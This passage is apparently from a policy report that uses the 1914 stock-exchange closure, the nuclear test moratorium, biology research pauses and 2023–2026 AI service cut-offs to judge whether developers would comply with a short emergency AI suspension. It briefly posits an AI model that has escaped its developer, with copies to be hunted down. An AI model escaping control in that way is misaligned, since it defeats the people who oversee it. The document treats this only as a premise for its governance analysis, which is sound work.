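Meanwhile, a few people had begun trading in New Street, behind the exchange. One committee member joked that the new market consisted of "four boys and a dog". By 11 August it had grown enough to worry the committee, and it soon had regular hours from ten until three. Silber thinks most of its brokers came from the Curb and from the Consolidated Stock Exchange, a smaller rival. The New York Stock Exchange could not expel them because they had never belonged to it.

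The committee therefore targeted what New Street needed. It barred members from trading there and, on 11 August, from settling trades for those who did. It asked banks not to use New Street prices to value shares held as collateral, and persuaded one or two large lenders to stop financing the dealers. From 12 August members could trade through the clearing house, but never below the closing prices of 30 July. Noble also asked newspapers not to print New Street prices, and the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* complied. The *Morning Telegraph*, a theatre and racing paper that did not depend on Wall Street for news, printed them anyway. Silber found its price tables pasted into the committee's records, so the committee had been following the prices closely.

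Silber used these clippings to measure how well the outside market worked, taking 71 stocks with prices on at least ten of 28 days between 25 August and 26 October. He calculated the bid-ask spread, the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, as a percentage of the midpoint between them. A narrow gap means that people can trade quickly at little cost. The average spread was 2.47 percent on New Street, compared with 1.34 percent on the exchange before it closed, so trading cost more but was still quite possible. Prices were close to their July level in late August, about 2.5 percent below it in September, and almost 9 percent below it in late October. The *Wall Street Journal* had suggested much larger discounts, likening New Street's prices to those of refugees selling at 30 or 40 percent off.

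New Street was often the only place where a seller could find a buyer. On more than 60 percent of the days studied, the average stock's asking price there was below the minimum that the clearing house allowed. Silber also found narrower spreads where the asking price was further below the minimum, and concludes that orders moved to New Street when the official price was furthest from the market price. This is limited evidence, because Silber had no daily trading volumes and a narrow spread itself tends to lower the asking price, which explains part of the relationship. But Noble also reports that the clearing house's business almost ceased and New Street's grew when prices fell, and that trade returned to the clearing house when prices recovered.

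The leak still stayed small. According to a *New York Times* estimate that Silber cites, New Street's turnover averaged 8,000 to 12,000 shares a day from September to November and reached 40,000 for several days in October. The same stocks had averaged about 250,000 a day on the exchange in the month before it closed, so the outside market was usually 3 to 5 percent of the normal one, and 16 percent at its peak. The closure was meant to keep falling prices from setting off a chain of called loans and bankruptcies. Trading on New Street did not set off such a chain, so in this sense the leakage was never material, even though it had begun in the first days of the closure.

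New Street may even have prolonged the closure. Noble calls it a "safety valve" that let desperate owners sell, and concludes that it did more good than harm. Silber argues that it also relieved the pressure to reopen, which helped McAdoo keep the exchange shut until the new Federal Reserve Banks opened on 16 November.

Pressure to relax the rules also came from firms that had complied. Bond dealers, who were paying interest on inventory they could not sell, appealed to the committee on 19 August and won permission for supervised sales on 9 September. Supervised trading in unlisted shares followed in late September. Listed bonds returned to the trading floor on 28 November, some listed stocks on 12 December and the rest three days later. By then rising exports had eased the fear that European sellers would drain the country of gold. Minimum prices stayed until April 1915 as a precaution.

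By the fourteenth day of the closure, there had been an improper bond offer and an advertisement for an illicit market, a street market was operating daily, and an official alternative was two days old. During the panic of 1873 the exchange closed for only ten days. Noble writes that this was too short for an organised outside market to form, although people traded securities for cash in the financial district every day. Both closures leaked within days. The record of embargoes suggested only about a 10 percent chance of a first leak within a fortnight, which looks much too low for a restriction on people who already have the goods and know the buyers.

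### Why some closures held better

Compliance was best where people who defied a closure could lose their livelihood. An airline that flew in closed airspace risked losing its operating licence, and its pilots risked losing theirs. Stockbrokers who traded on New Street risked losing their seat on the exchange, so the trading there was done by brokers who had no seat. Most AI developers hold no general licence that a regulator could withdraw overnight. Governments would need to have some other penalty ready before a suspension began, or rely on goodwill, as voluntary moratoria do.

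When outsiders and the committee could not agree in 1914, the committee appealed to the banks, which could penalize almost any dealer by calling in its loans. Cloud operators and chip owners might play a similar role in an AI suspension, since a small number of them control the computing power. But the banks shared the brokers' fear of a crash, whereas a cloud operator that also developed AI would be policing its rivals and perhaps itself.

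Airlines lost money during both the volcanic ash ban and the 737 MAX grounding, but the first lasted five days and the second twenty months, so daily losses alone do not explain the difference. In the ash case, the companies losing money could also produce evidence against the ban, and did so within two days. AI developers would be in a similar position, because they hold the suspended models and much of the expertise needed to test them. A developer could publish reassuring results within the first week. A fourteen-day suspension could then give way to a looser rule on day six, as the ash ban did, whether or not the results were sound. Governments could reduce this risk by stating at the outset what evidence would end the suspension and who would have to check it.

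The comparison with aviation is weakest on visibility, because computing is far harder to observe than flying. Radar shows an aircraft in closed airspace, and passengers, airport staff and competitors would notice it too. The lack of recorded evasion in 2001 and 2010 is therefore good evidence that hardly anyone evaded the closures. A similar lack of recorded evasion after two weeks of an AI suspension would be much weaker evidence of compliance.

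The closest parallel to hidden computing is the bond offer that one firm privately made to another in August 1914. The committee learned of it only because the Baltimore exchange complained, and it could not know how many other offers had gone unreported. A secret training job might have no second party who could complain. Leakage of 3 to 5 percent, like New Street's in most weeks, would do little damage in two weeks if the suspension only had to keep rivals level, but it could defeat a weakest-link suspension, which a single violator can undo.

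## Voluntary moratoria on nuclear tests and virus research

Airlines and stockbrokers obeyed emergency closures largely because they could lose their livelihoods by defying them. Rivals have sometimes suspended their activities without such a threat. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain refrained from nuclear tests for almost three years from late 1958. Biologists twice halted experiments they feared might be dangerous, for about seven months in 1974–75 and for a year from January 2012. The nuclear moratorium ended with two days' notice and a rapid series of explosions, whereas both biological pauses ended quietly.

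### A moratorium without a treaty

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests at the end of March 1958. That summer, scientific experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva. The experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of negotiations on 31 October, provided that the Soviet Union did not test. The ten weeks' notice gave the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union time for extra tests before the deadline.

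The three governments made separate declarations and signed nothing. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Announced United States Nuclear Tests* (1990) calls the American stop "unilateral", with an understanding that the Soviet Union would also refrain. It is unclear whether the Soviet Union had agreed to stop. President Kennedy later said that it had, but *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history by a scientist who helped run the American tests, reports that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted the date for talks but not the moratorium. Soviet tests continued until 3 November.

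If the Soviet Union had agreed to the moratorium, it committed the first breach within days by testing nuclear weapons. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* of 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) declared that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, but that the country would continue its own suspension "for the time being". No further Soviet tests followed, and the moratorium survived.

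The moratorium lasted much longer than its stated term. In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended the term by two months, to 31 December, and the Soviet Union promised not to test until another country did, Time magazine reported. By November New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, was arguing on television for a return to testing. On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, let the term lapse. He said the United States considered itself free to test but would announce any resumption beforehand, without specifying how far in advance. The moratorium, by then fourteen months old, continued for another twenty months without an end date.

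The Soviet promise also depended on countries outside the arrangement, including France, which was testing in the Sahara. After the fourth French test, in April 1961, the Soviet negotiator said that further French tests might compel his country to resume testing. A developer in a country that had not joined an AI suspension could give a reluctant participant the same excuse.

### Preparing while complying

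The moratorium stopped only explosions. Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue, so a government could prepare to test without breaking its pledge.

American preparation to resume testing was partly secret and uneven. The day after Eisenhower's statement, an official named Bankhardt (1959) was already drafting an answer to inquiries about how ready the country was to resume. By Ogle's account, contractors in Nevada built eight to ten sites that could take a full-scale nuclear explosion, under the guise of readiness, earthquake research or the study of weapons effects. The weapons laboratories found similar reasons to keep their test staff. Meanwhile, the government took apart most of its test facilities in the Pacific. In July 1961, one laboratory asked for more construction in Nevada, but the general in charge refused because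 his orders were to do nothing that the press might notice. Ogle judges that the United States made few physical preparations before the Soviet Union resumed testing, and that it could return quickly because of months of planning on paper.

The Soviet Union began digging test tunnels on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya in 1960, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The digging is ambiguous evidence that the Soviet government was preparing to leave the moratorium. The treaty under negotiation might have banned only tests above ground, so a government that expected to sign it would also have needed tunnels. Soviet crews paused digging when atmospheric tests resumed.

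*An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) recounts, from participants' accounts, how Khrushchev told his weapons scientists at the Kremlin on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev angrily told him to leave politics to others. At the end of the month Khrushchev told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that he was under strong pressure to test but had so far held off the decision. In September, American intelligence analysts believed that work at the test sites had been under way for many months, but they dated the decision to late July, about two weeks too late (Office of the Historian, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing*, 1961).

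Soviet scientists took sixteen weeks, from the Kremlin meeting to 30 October, to design and build the largest bomb ever exploded, and for the first seven of those weeks their country was still formally observing the moratorium. An AI developer could likewise prepare during a ban on training runs by cleaning data, writing code and planning experiments. This would not count as defection unless the order covered it. The benefit would be small in fourteen days, perhaps a better-planned run afterwards, but could grow into a large head start over a long pause. Preparation would also make suspicion harder to settle, because a firm getting ready to restart lawfully on day fifteen would look much like one getting ready to defect on day ten.

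### Fourteen days in September

Moscow announced in a broadcast at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* adds that American intelligence had picked up the news slightly before the broadcast, so officials could start drafting a reply. The first explosion came on 1 September, and Ogle counts 45 explosions in 65 days.

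Kennedy hesitated briefly, and on 3 September 1961 he and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union tested again on the 4th and the 5th, and Kennedy authorised underground tests on the 5th. The first American test took place on 15 September, fourteen days after the first Soviet one. The United States could test this quickly because it had tunnels and boreholes in Nevada and was willing to learn less from the test. The general in charge told the laboratories that the schedule mattered more than the measurements. Without the Pacific facilities, the United States did not resume atmospheric tests until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

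The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) is the text of a televised address in which Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspections. He also rejected trying another while keeping test preparations constantly ready, arguing that top scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen and that large laboratories could not wait on standby for another country to break an agreement. Such a loss of readiness takes months, so engineers would be unlikely to leave, or forget how to run a training job, during a two-week AI suspension.

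The Soviet return to testing in 1961 thus ended the moratorium within two weeks. The moratorium had survived Soviet tests in November 1958, which stopped within days while Eisenhower chose to wait. By 1961, Moscow had publicly renounced the moratorium and begun a long series of tests, so the United States had little reason to keep waiting. An AI suspension might likewise survive a developer that shut down a few days late, but probably not one that announced it was resuming work.

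The Soviet Union gained less from its surprise tests than the number of explosions suggests. Kennedy told Americans that the tests had not given it nuclear superiority, though its laboratories could draw on the data for two or three years. According to the intelligence estimate, new designs from the tests were very unlikely to become usable weapons within a few months. The United States could therefore lose seven weeks to secret preparation and eight months to rebuilding its atmospheric programme without facing a decisive disadvantage.

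### Whether anyone tested in secret

At the time, nobody in Washington could be sure that the Soviet Union was complying. The control posts proposed by the Geneva experts had not been built. In early 1961 an American panel generally agreed that a country could, with enough effort, hide tests underground or at high altitude. When the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk whether he thought the Soviets were testing, Rusk replied that it was difficult to know and that a negative was always hard to prove.

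In the 1985 foreword to Ogle's history, a former weapons-laboratory director who distrusted Soviet intentions wrote that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested between November 1958 and September 1961. The physicist Edward Teller had publicly maintained that the Soviets were testing underground all along, and a senior congressman cited the possibility of secret tests when he urged Kennedy to resume testing. Their suspicions were apparently wrong, but they added to the pressure to abandon the moratorium. A false rumour of cheating could similarly harm an AI suspension well before anyone could disprove it.

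### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Concern about it grew first among a small group who knew one another. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes an evening in 1971 when about eighty participants in a summer school in Sicily argued about the hazards. The host had invited the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, who was planning to combine DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria.

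On 26 July 1974, Berg and several colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and another leading journal. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains that they asked scientists to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. They asked only for caution with a third kind, joining animal DNA to plasmids, and called for a conference to discuss the risks. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and, according to *Trust in Science*, refined the ban and lifted part of it.

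The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people it had infected but did not spread from person to person. By autumn 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets. A board that advises the US government recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the work without details that could help someone misuse it, and the dispute became worldwide news.

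In January 2012 both papers' lead authors and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that it covered any work on highly pathogenic H5N1 that would produce viruses "more transmissible in mammals", and all experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. In March the advisory board reversed itself and backed full publication, but the researchers extended the pause. After almost eight more months, three of the leading flu researchers called for work to resume because some countries had met the conditions and others were close. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, presented draft funding rules to flu researchers in December. The original signatories and one newcomer declared the pause over in January 2013, and NIH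 issued the final rules on 21 February.

*COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* gives the length of the H5N1 pause as "more than 8 months", probably because the figure runs to the call for research to resume rather than to the pause's formal end.

The evidence that biologists complied with these pauses is weaker than their reputation suggests. Epstein mentions neither violations nor inspections during the H5N1 pause. Unlike a nuclear test, a forbidden experiment would have left no seismic signal or fallout, so the main evidence is the researchers' own word and the lack of published results from such work. Much of the recombinant DNA story rests on participants' later recollections, and *A Controversy On Tape* examines how oral history and mythmaking shaped the record of that debate. Nobody verified compliance, but it is reasonable to think that nearly everyone complied, because the incentives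 to cheat were weak.

### Why the biologists had little reason to cheat

Few people could do the suspended work, and the most important of them had asked for the pause. Fouchier and Kawaoka were the obvious candidates to break it in 2012, but both had publicly committed to it. They had already finished the experiments that caused the dispute, so the pause delayed only their follow-up work. They also had papers waiting at two journals and a good reason to look responsible.

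Virologists gain from a discovery mainly by publishing it, which limited the value of a secret two-month lead, even though scientists race one another for priority. A paper based on experiments done during the pause would have revealed the breach to editors and colleagues who knew about the commitment. The laboratories also relied on few funders. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that the US government had funded both, even though one was Dutch. This dependence on journals and funders could matter even if neither threatened anyone.

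A funder can also impose a pause. In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause had no fixed end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which it did in December 2017. Officials could grant exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. The funding pause lasted three times as long as the H5N1 pause, but it was not voluntary and did not bind privately funded researchers.

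Both voluntary pauses in biology were also narrow. A flu laboratory could continue most of its other research, and a molecular biologist in 1974 could continue almost everything. An AI suspension that stopped only new training runs would be closer to these pauses than one that also stopped internal use of the best models. The broader suspension could leave much of a developer's research staff with little to do.

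### Stated terms and what followed them

| Restraint | Term at the start | Later changes | Actual length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year | Two more months, then no term | 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed on two days' notice |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a planned conference | None | About 7 months | The conference narrowed the ban |
| H5N1 flu, 2012 | 60 days | About ten more months | 12 months | The signatories declared it over |
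| US virus funding, 2014 | Until a new policy | None | About 3 years | The government adopted the policy |

A short moratorium can win support from people who would reject a long one. In November 1959 John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built the country's nuclear weapons, said he would accept a brief extension of the test moratorium while talks continued. *U.S. A-Test Ban* (Papers Past) reports that he asked for renewal "on a week-to-week basis" and opposed an indefinite one. *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963) also put off American tests during new talks in January 1963 but ruled out another "indefinite moratorium". Thirty-nine flu researchers signed up for a 60-day moratorium in 2012, and it is doubtful that all of them would have signed up for a year.

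Extensions then made both restraints last much longer than their first terms, with very different results. The flu researchers could see an end approaching, because governments were writing rules and NIH was asking for comments on a draft. The nuclear powers had only their negotiations, which Kennedy said had reached 353 sessions without an agreement. Neither side knew when the other would resume testing, and each had reasons to expect it soon. In early 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume tests if 60 days of talks brought no agreement, and by July a Gallup poll showed Americans favouring resumption by more than two to one. The intelligence estimate of September 1961 suggests that Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. When Moscow broke the moratorium, it accused the Americans of being about to test underground, a charge that had some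 basis because tunnels were ready in Nevada.

The test moratorium collapsed for other reasons besides its missing end date. American officials began planning for a return to testing in late 1958, when the first year had barely started. Khrushchev was also dealing with the Berlin crisis, and Soviet weapons designers wanted data for missile defence. But without a date or a process for ending the moratorium, it was prudent for both governments to prepare to leave, and each side's preparations gave the other more reason to prepare. A fourteen-day suspension of AI work that governments renewed several times could develop the same problem. Extending it to a new fixed date, tied to a particular task such as finishing a search for copies of an escaped model, would follow the flu researchers' example more closely than announcing that it would continue until further notice.

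### Where AI developers fit

Much like the nuclear powers, AI developers want their suspended work to give them an advantage over particular rivals. They can use a new model internally as soon as it is ready, without needing a journal to accept it. They keep much of their work secret, and their staff and investors may press them to resume, as generals and weapons scientists pressed Kennedy and Khrushchev. No common funder can stop all of them by withholding grants. Cloud companies and chip makers come closest to having that power, but they earn money when developers use more computing.

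Like the biologists, the leading AI developers are a small group with rare skills, and their researchers may recognise a danger before governments do. In the emergency, they would also share a fear of a system that had already escaped. The Soviet Union and the United States shared a fear of nuclear war, but many officials on both sides believed that more tests would make them safer. A developer that was afraid of an escaped model would have no comparable reason to resume work, unless it thought that a more capable model of its own was the best defence.

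A fourteen-day AI suspension would be shorter than the first stated term of any of these restraints, and no participant openly abandoned one in its first 60 days. The Soviet tests of early November 1958 are the only documented violation in a first fortnight, if they count as one. The sample is tiny and favours pauses that became famous because they held, but it suggests that early trouble in a suspension among rivals is more likely to come from a party stopping late, or a dispute over whether it has stopped, than from a party openly withdrawing. Eisenhower could wait a week in 1958 because a few extra tests did not change the military balance. Governments could be as patient about a training job that stopped three days late, but not about a data centre still running copies of the escaped model.

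## How users and rivals reacted when AI services were cut off

Governments, developers and technical faults have interrupted AI services for anywhere from a few hours to several weeks. These interruptions are most relevant to a suspension that covers serving models to users, because they involved the same firms and products. In every case, however, users had alternatives.

| Interruption | Kind | What stayed available |
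|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | Ban by a regulator | ChatGPT in other countries; other AI tools in Italy |
| Photo recognition in Chinese chatbots, June 2025 | Voluntary restriction during an exam | The chatbots' other features |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, January 2026 | Ban by two governments | Grok in other countries; rival chatbots |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Ban on foreign users, which Anthropic applied to everyone | Other developers' models |
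| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 3 September 2026 | Faults | Chinese models such as Zhipu's GLM |

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against OpenAI. The Garante saw no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT, and it objected that nothing kept young children from using the chatbot. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and OpenAI then blocked users in Italy.

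On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet, and its managers spoke to the authority by video two days later. The decision that followed, Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), listed nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April. The authority would lift the ban once OpenAI had met those seven. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, give people a way to object, and ask users their age. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023) reports that the service returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline. The investigation continued, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023), so the authority did not have to settle every question before letting the service resume.

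In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used Italy's ban to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and in two countries where ChatGPT still worked, Austria and France. Their main measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the Monday and Tuesday after it, then subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy.

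About 2.4 percent of users who named an employer or other organisation in their profile published a release on an average day. The ban lowered that share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, or about half. Over the next three working days, the estimated fall was 0.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that output recovered within days, probably because programmers had found ways around the ban.

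The 50 percent figure is imprecise because releases are rare, and the standard error is compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. The same users' total activity on GitHub did not change significantly, and users who named no organisation showed no clear effect. A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first paper with a larger study. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italian users resolved fewer of the bugs and requests listed in their projects. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to record some output in the first two working days. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down with faulty code or distracting them.

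*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer comparison, found a lasting loss. It tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity, measured as a combined count of new projects, code changes and proposed changes, by 6.4 percent, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 percent. When ChatGPT returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6 percent, which suggests that many users had waited for it or went back to it quickly.

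Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to show the effect on software, which people plan, write and test over weeks. That is reasonable, but a four-week comparison is more likely to be affected by unrelated differences between countries. For example, 25 April is a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The ban probably reduced programmers' output only slightly in its first days and perhaps by several percent over the month. A loss of 6.4 percent over ten working days is about two-thirds of a day's work per programmer.

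### How users got around the ban

Italians started looking for ways to reach ChatGPT almost immediately. A virtual private network (VPN) could get around the ban by routing a user's traffic through another country, so that the user appeared to be there. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used search data from other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have looked up VPNs without the ban. Google's 100-point index of these searches was 52 points above the estimate on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, and averaged 21 points above it over the working week.

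Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted users of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to recognise and refuse, rose by about 9 percent that week, while use of its ordinary entry points hardly changed. These figures are better evidence that people tried to get around the ban than that they succeeded, since the researchers had no daily data on VPN use and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs or other AI models could have distorted their results and concluded that this was unlikely.

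Programmers could also legally use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, throughout because the order covered only ChatGPT. An emergency order that named a product rather than an activity could leave a similar gap.

Italian users began evading the ChatGPT block within one working day, but VPNs could help them only because the service was still running outside Italy. If a developer withdrew a model worldwide, a VPN would not restore access. The Italian case is therefore a good guide to a suspension that a few governments impose at their own borders, but a poor guide to one in which developers themselves stop serving their models. The evasion also came from users, while OpenAI complied, and whether a fourteen-day suspension of AI development would hold depends far more on what developers do.

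People now rely on AI much more than they did in April 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, so the losses measured in Italy probably understate those a similar ban would cause today. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and has hundreds of millions now, according to *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026). That study asked office workers and other knowledge workers to go without language models for four days and keep a diary, because most earlier research had examined people who still had access.

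### Restrictions and bans since 2025

In June 2025 several Chinese AI firms restricted photo analysis in their chatbots at the same time, during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, which lasts a few days. Candidates with hidden phones could have used the feature to cheat by photographing questions. During exam hours, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi stopped analysing photos, while Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao refused to answer photographed exam questions. The firms restored the feature after the exam.

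The exam restriction was voluntary in form, although officials may have asked for it. It is the closest example of a short, coordinated suspension among competing AI developers. Conditions were nearly ideal, because everyone knew the end date, each firm gave up very little, and anyone with a phone could check within seconds whether a rival had kept the feature on. A developer that kept serving a model during an AI suspension would be almost as easy to catch, since customers have to be able to find the service. The exam restriction does not show whether firms would comply if they had to give up most of their income.

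By 11 January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia had banned access to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, amid an outcry over sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. France did not immediately follow. Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026) reports that France's AI ambassador, Clara Chappaz, would not say whether it would, but said an international response was under consideration. Individual governments can evidently act before an international response is ready, but until others join them, the developer can keep its machines running for the rest of the world.

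The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 had much wider effects. It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that it nevertheless complied the same day. Access did not begin to return for nineteen days, so a leading developer stopped serving its most advanced models for longer than a fourteen-day suspension would last, even though it disputed the order. However, it was legally required to comply, and the order did not restrict its research.

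Rivals and foreign governments reacted while the models were still off. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported talk of a "wake-up call" the day after the cut-off. By 17 June, European and Canadian leaders were worried that American rules could cut off projects in their countries without warning (Martindale, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, 2026). Shen's *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (2026) described an opening for Chinese developers seeking more customers abroad. On 26 June, two weeks into the cut-off, OpenAI confined the limited release of a new model to the United States (Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026).

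These reactions did not obviously shorten the cut-off, but they could make a later one harder. A government whose hospitals or ministries lost access to a model overnight has a reason to buy from several countries or run models on its own machines. A future suspension would have to include each new supplier.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within about an hour and a half of one another. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Error rates for Anthropic's Claude models began to climb at about 9:23 a.m. in New York, and Grok went offline two minutes later, according to *海外三大AI模型集体宕机近4小时* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI's problems started at 10:43.

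The companies gave different explanations. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed after 34 minutes, though a second period of errors followed. Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem that ended at 12:16 p.m. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the partners that use it. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers have identified no common cause.

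The failures spread to products built on these models. Cursor, a widely used programming tool, announced that some of its services had stopped because the models behind them had failed. 凤凰网 reports that, at the peak, more than 37,000 people worldwide had filed fault reports about OpenAI's services.

Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, posted "We are still up" on X that evening, Chinese time. The same evening, it announced that subscribers could use GLM-5.3-Flash for free in its own programming tool from 11 p.m. to 9 a.m. every night until 20 September. Subscribers who used the model in other supported tools would get double their usual allowance.

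If the hours are Beijing time, the free period ran from 11 a.m. to 9 p.m. in New York, and the first one would have begun more than an hour before Claude recovered. Zhipu presumably has spare capacity while its Chinese customers sleep, which it could offer to Americans at little cost. It may have planned the promotion before the outage, and 凤凰网 doesn't say how many people took it up. The episode is good evidence that a non-participant could start competing for a suspended developer's customers within hours, but not that those customers would switch.

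Some users would surely switch to a rival outside the suspension if the alternative were two weeks without service. A programmer can often replace one model with another by changing a setting, whereas a bank or hospital may need months to approve a new supplier. The rival would also need chips to serve its new users, and might have to take some of them from its own research. The rush of customers could therefore slow its progress towards more capable models during those two weeks, though the extra revenue would help it later.

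The outages are not evidence of whether developers would comply with a suspension. None of the three developers had chosen to stop, so none was tempted to cheat, and all were trying to restart as fast as they could. A service can also fail while its developer's training runs continue elsewhere. Users knew that the developers were working on repairs, and they might behave differently if a government told them that the service would be gone for two weeks. Evidence on whether developers hold back has to come from deliberate stops, such as OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026.

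### What a day of waiting costs

Suppose that a developer owns a computing site that cost $50 billion and writes off the cost evenly over five years. The daily write-off is

$50 billion ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ $27 million.

If the whole site stands idle for fourteen days, the developer loses about $384 million worth of use from its machines, or 0.8 percent of what it paid for them. It has already spent that money, so the loss is two weeks of the machines' working life rather than a new expense.

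The true cost could be higher or lower. New chips lose value fastest at first, because better ones soon appear. If the site lost 40 percent of its value in its first year, each idle day would cost $55 million. A developer that had borrowed the full price at 7 percent would also owe its lenders almost $10 million a day in interest. It would save some electricity, but a site that draws one gigawatt and pays $60 per megawatt-hour spends only about $1.4 million a day on power.

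Lost sales are a separate cost, equal to about $27 million a day for every $10 billion of annual revenue. A developer with $50 billion a year in revenue from AI services would lose about $137 million a day, or $1.9 billion over fourteen days, if it stopped serving entirely. The losses might arrive slowly, because many subscribers pay by the month and might not receive refunds, but businesses that pay for each use would stop paying at once. Adding the write-off of the machines that serve customers to these figures would be double counting, since revenue pays for those machines.

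### Stopping training and stopping serving

Suspending training would cost much less than suspending service to customers. In Gan's illustrative split, half of a developer's computing goes to capability research and 45 percent to customers. Applied to the $50 billion site, a halt to capability research would idle machines worth about $14 million a day, or $192 million over a fortnight. If the remaining machines earned $20 billion a year from customers, a halt to serving would cost $767 million over the same period, four times as much. These are invented round numbers, but halting training would still cost less even if the revenue were half as large.

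The developer could also make a training halt easier to bear by using the idle half of its chips to serve customers, for instance with faster answers or higher usage limits. But the halt would then be harder to check, because the chips would stay busy. A developer that stopped serving customers could likewise use the freed chips for research unless the suspension covered both.

The write-off leaves out the value of the research. A developer buys chips because it expects to gain more from them than they cost, and near a breakthrough two weeks of research could be worth far more than $192 million. If every rival stops too, most of that value is only postponed, so the cost of a training halt depends mainly on what competitors do. The cost of a serving halt also depends on competitors, but much of it would remain even if all of them stopped.

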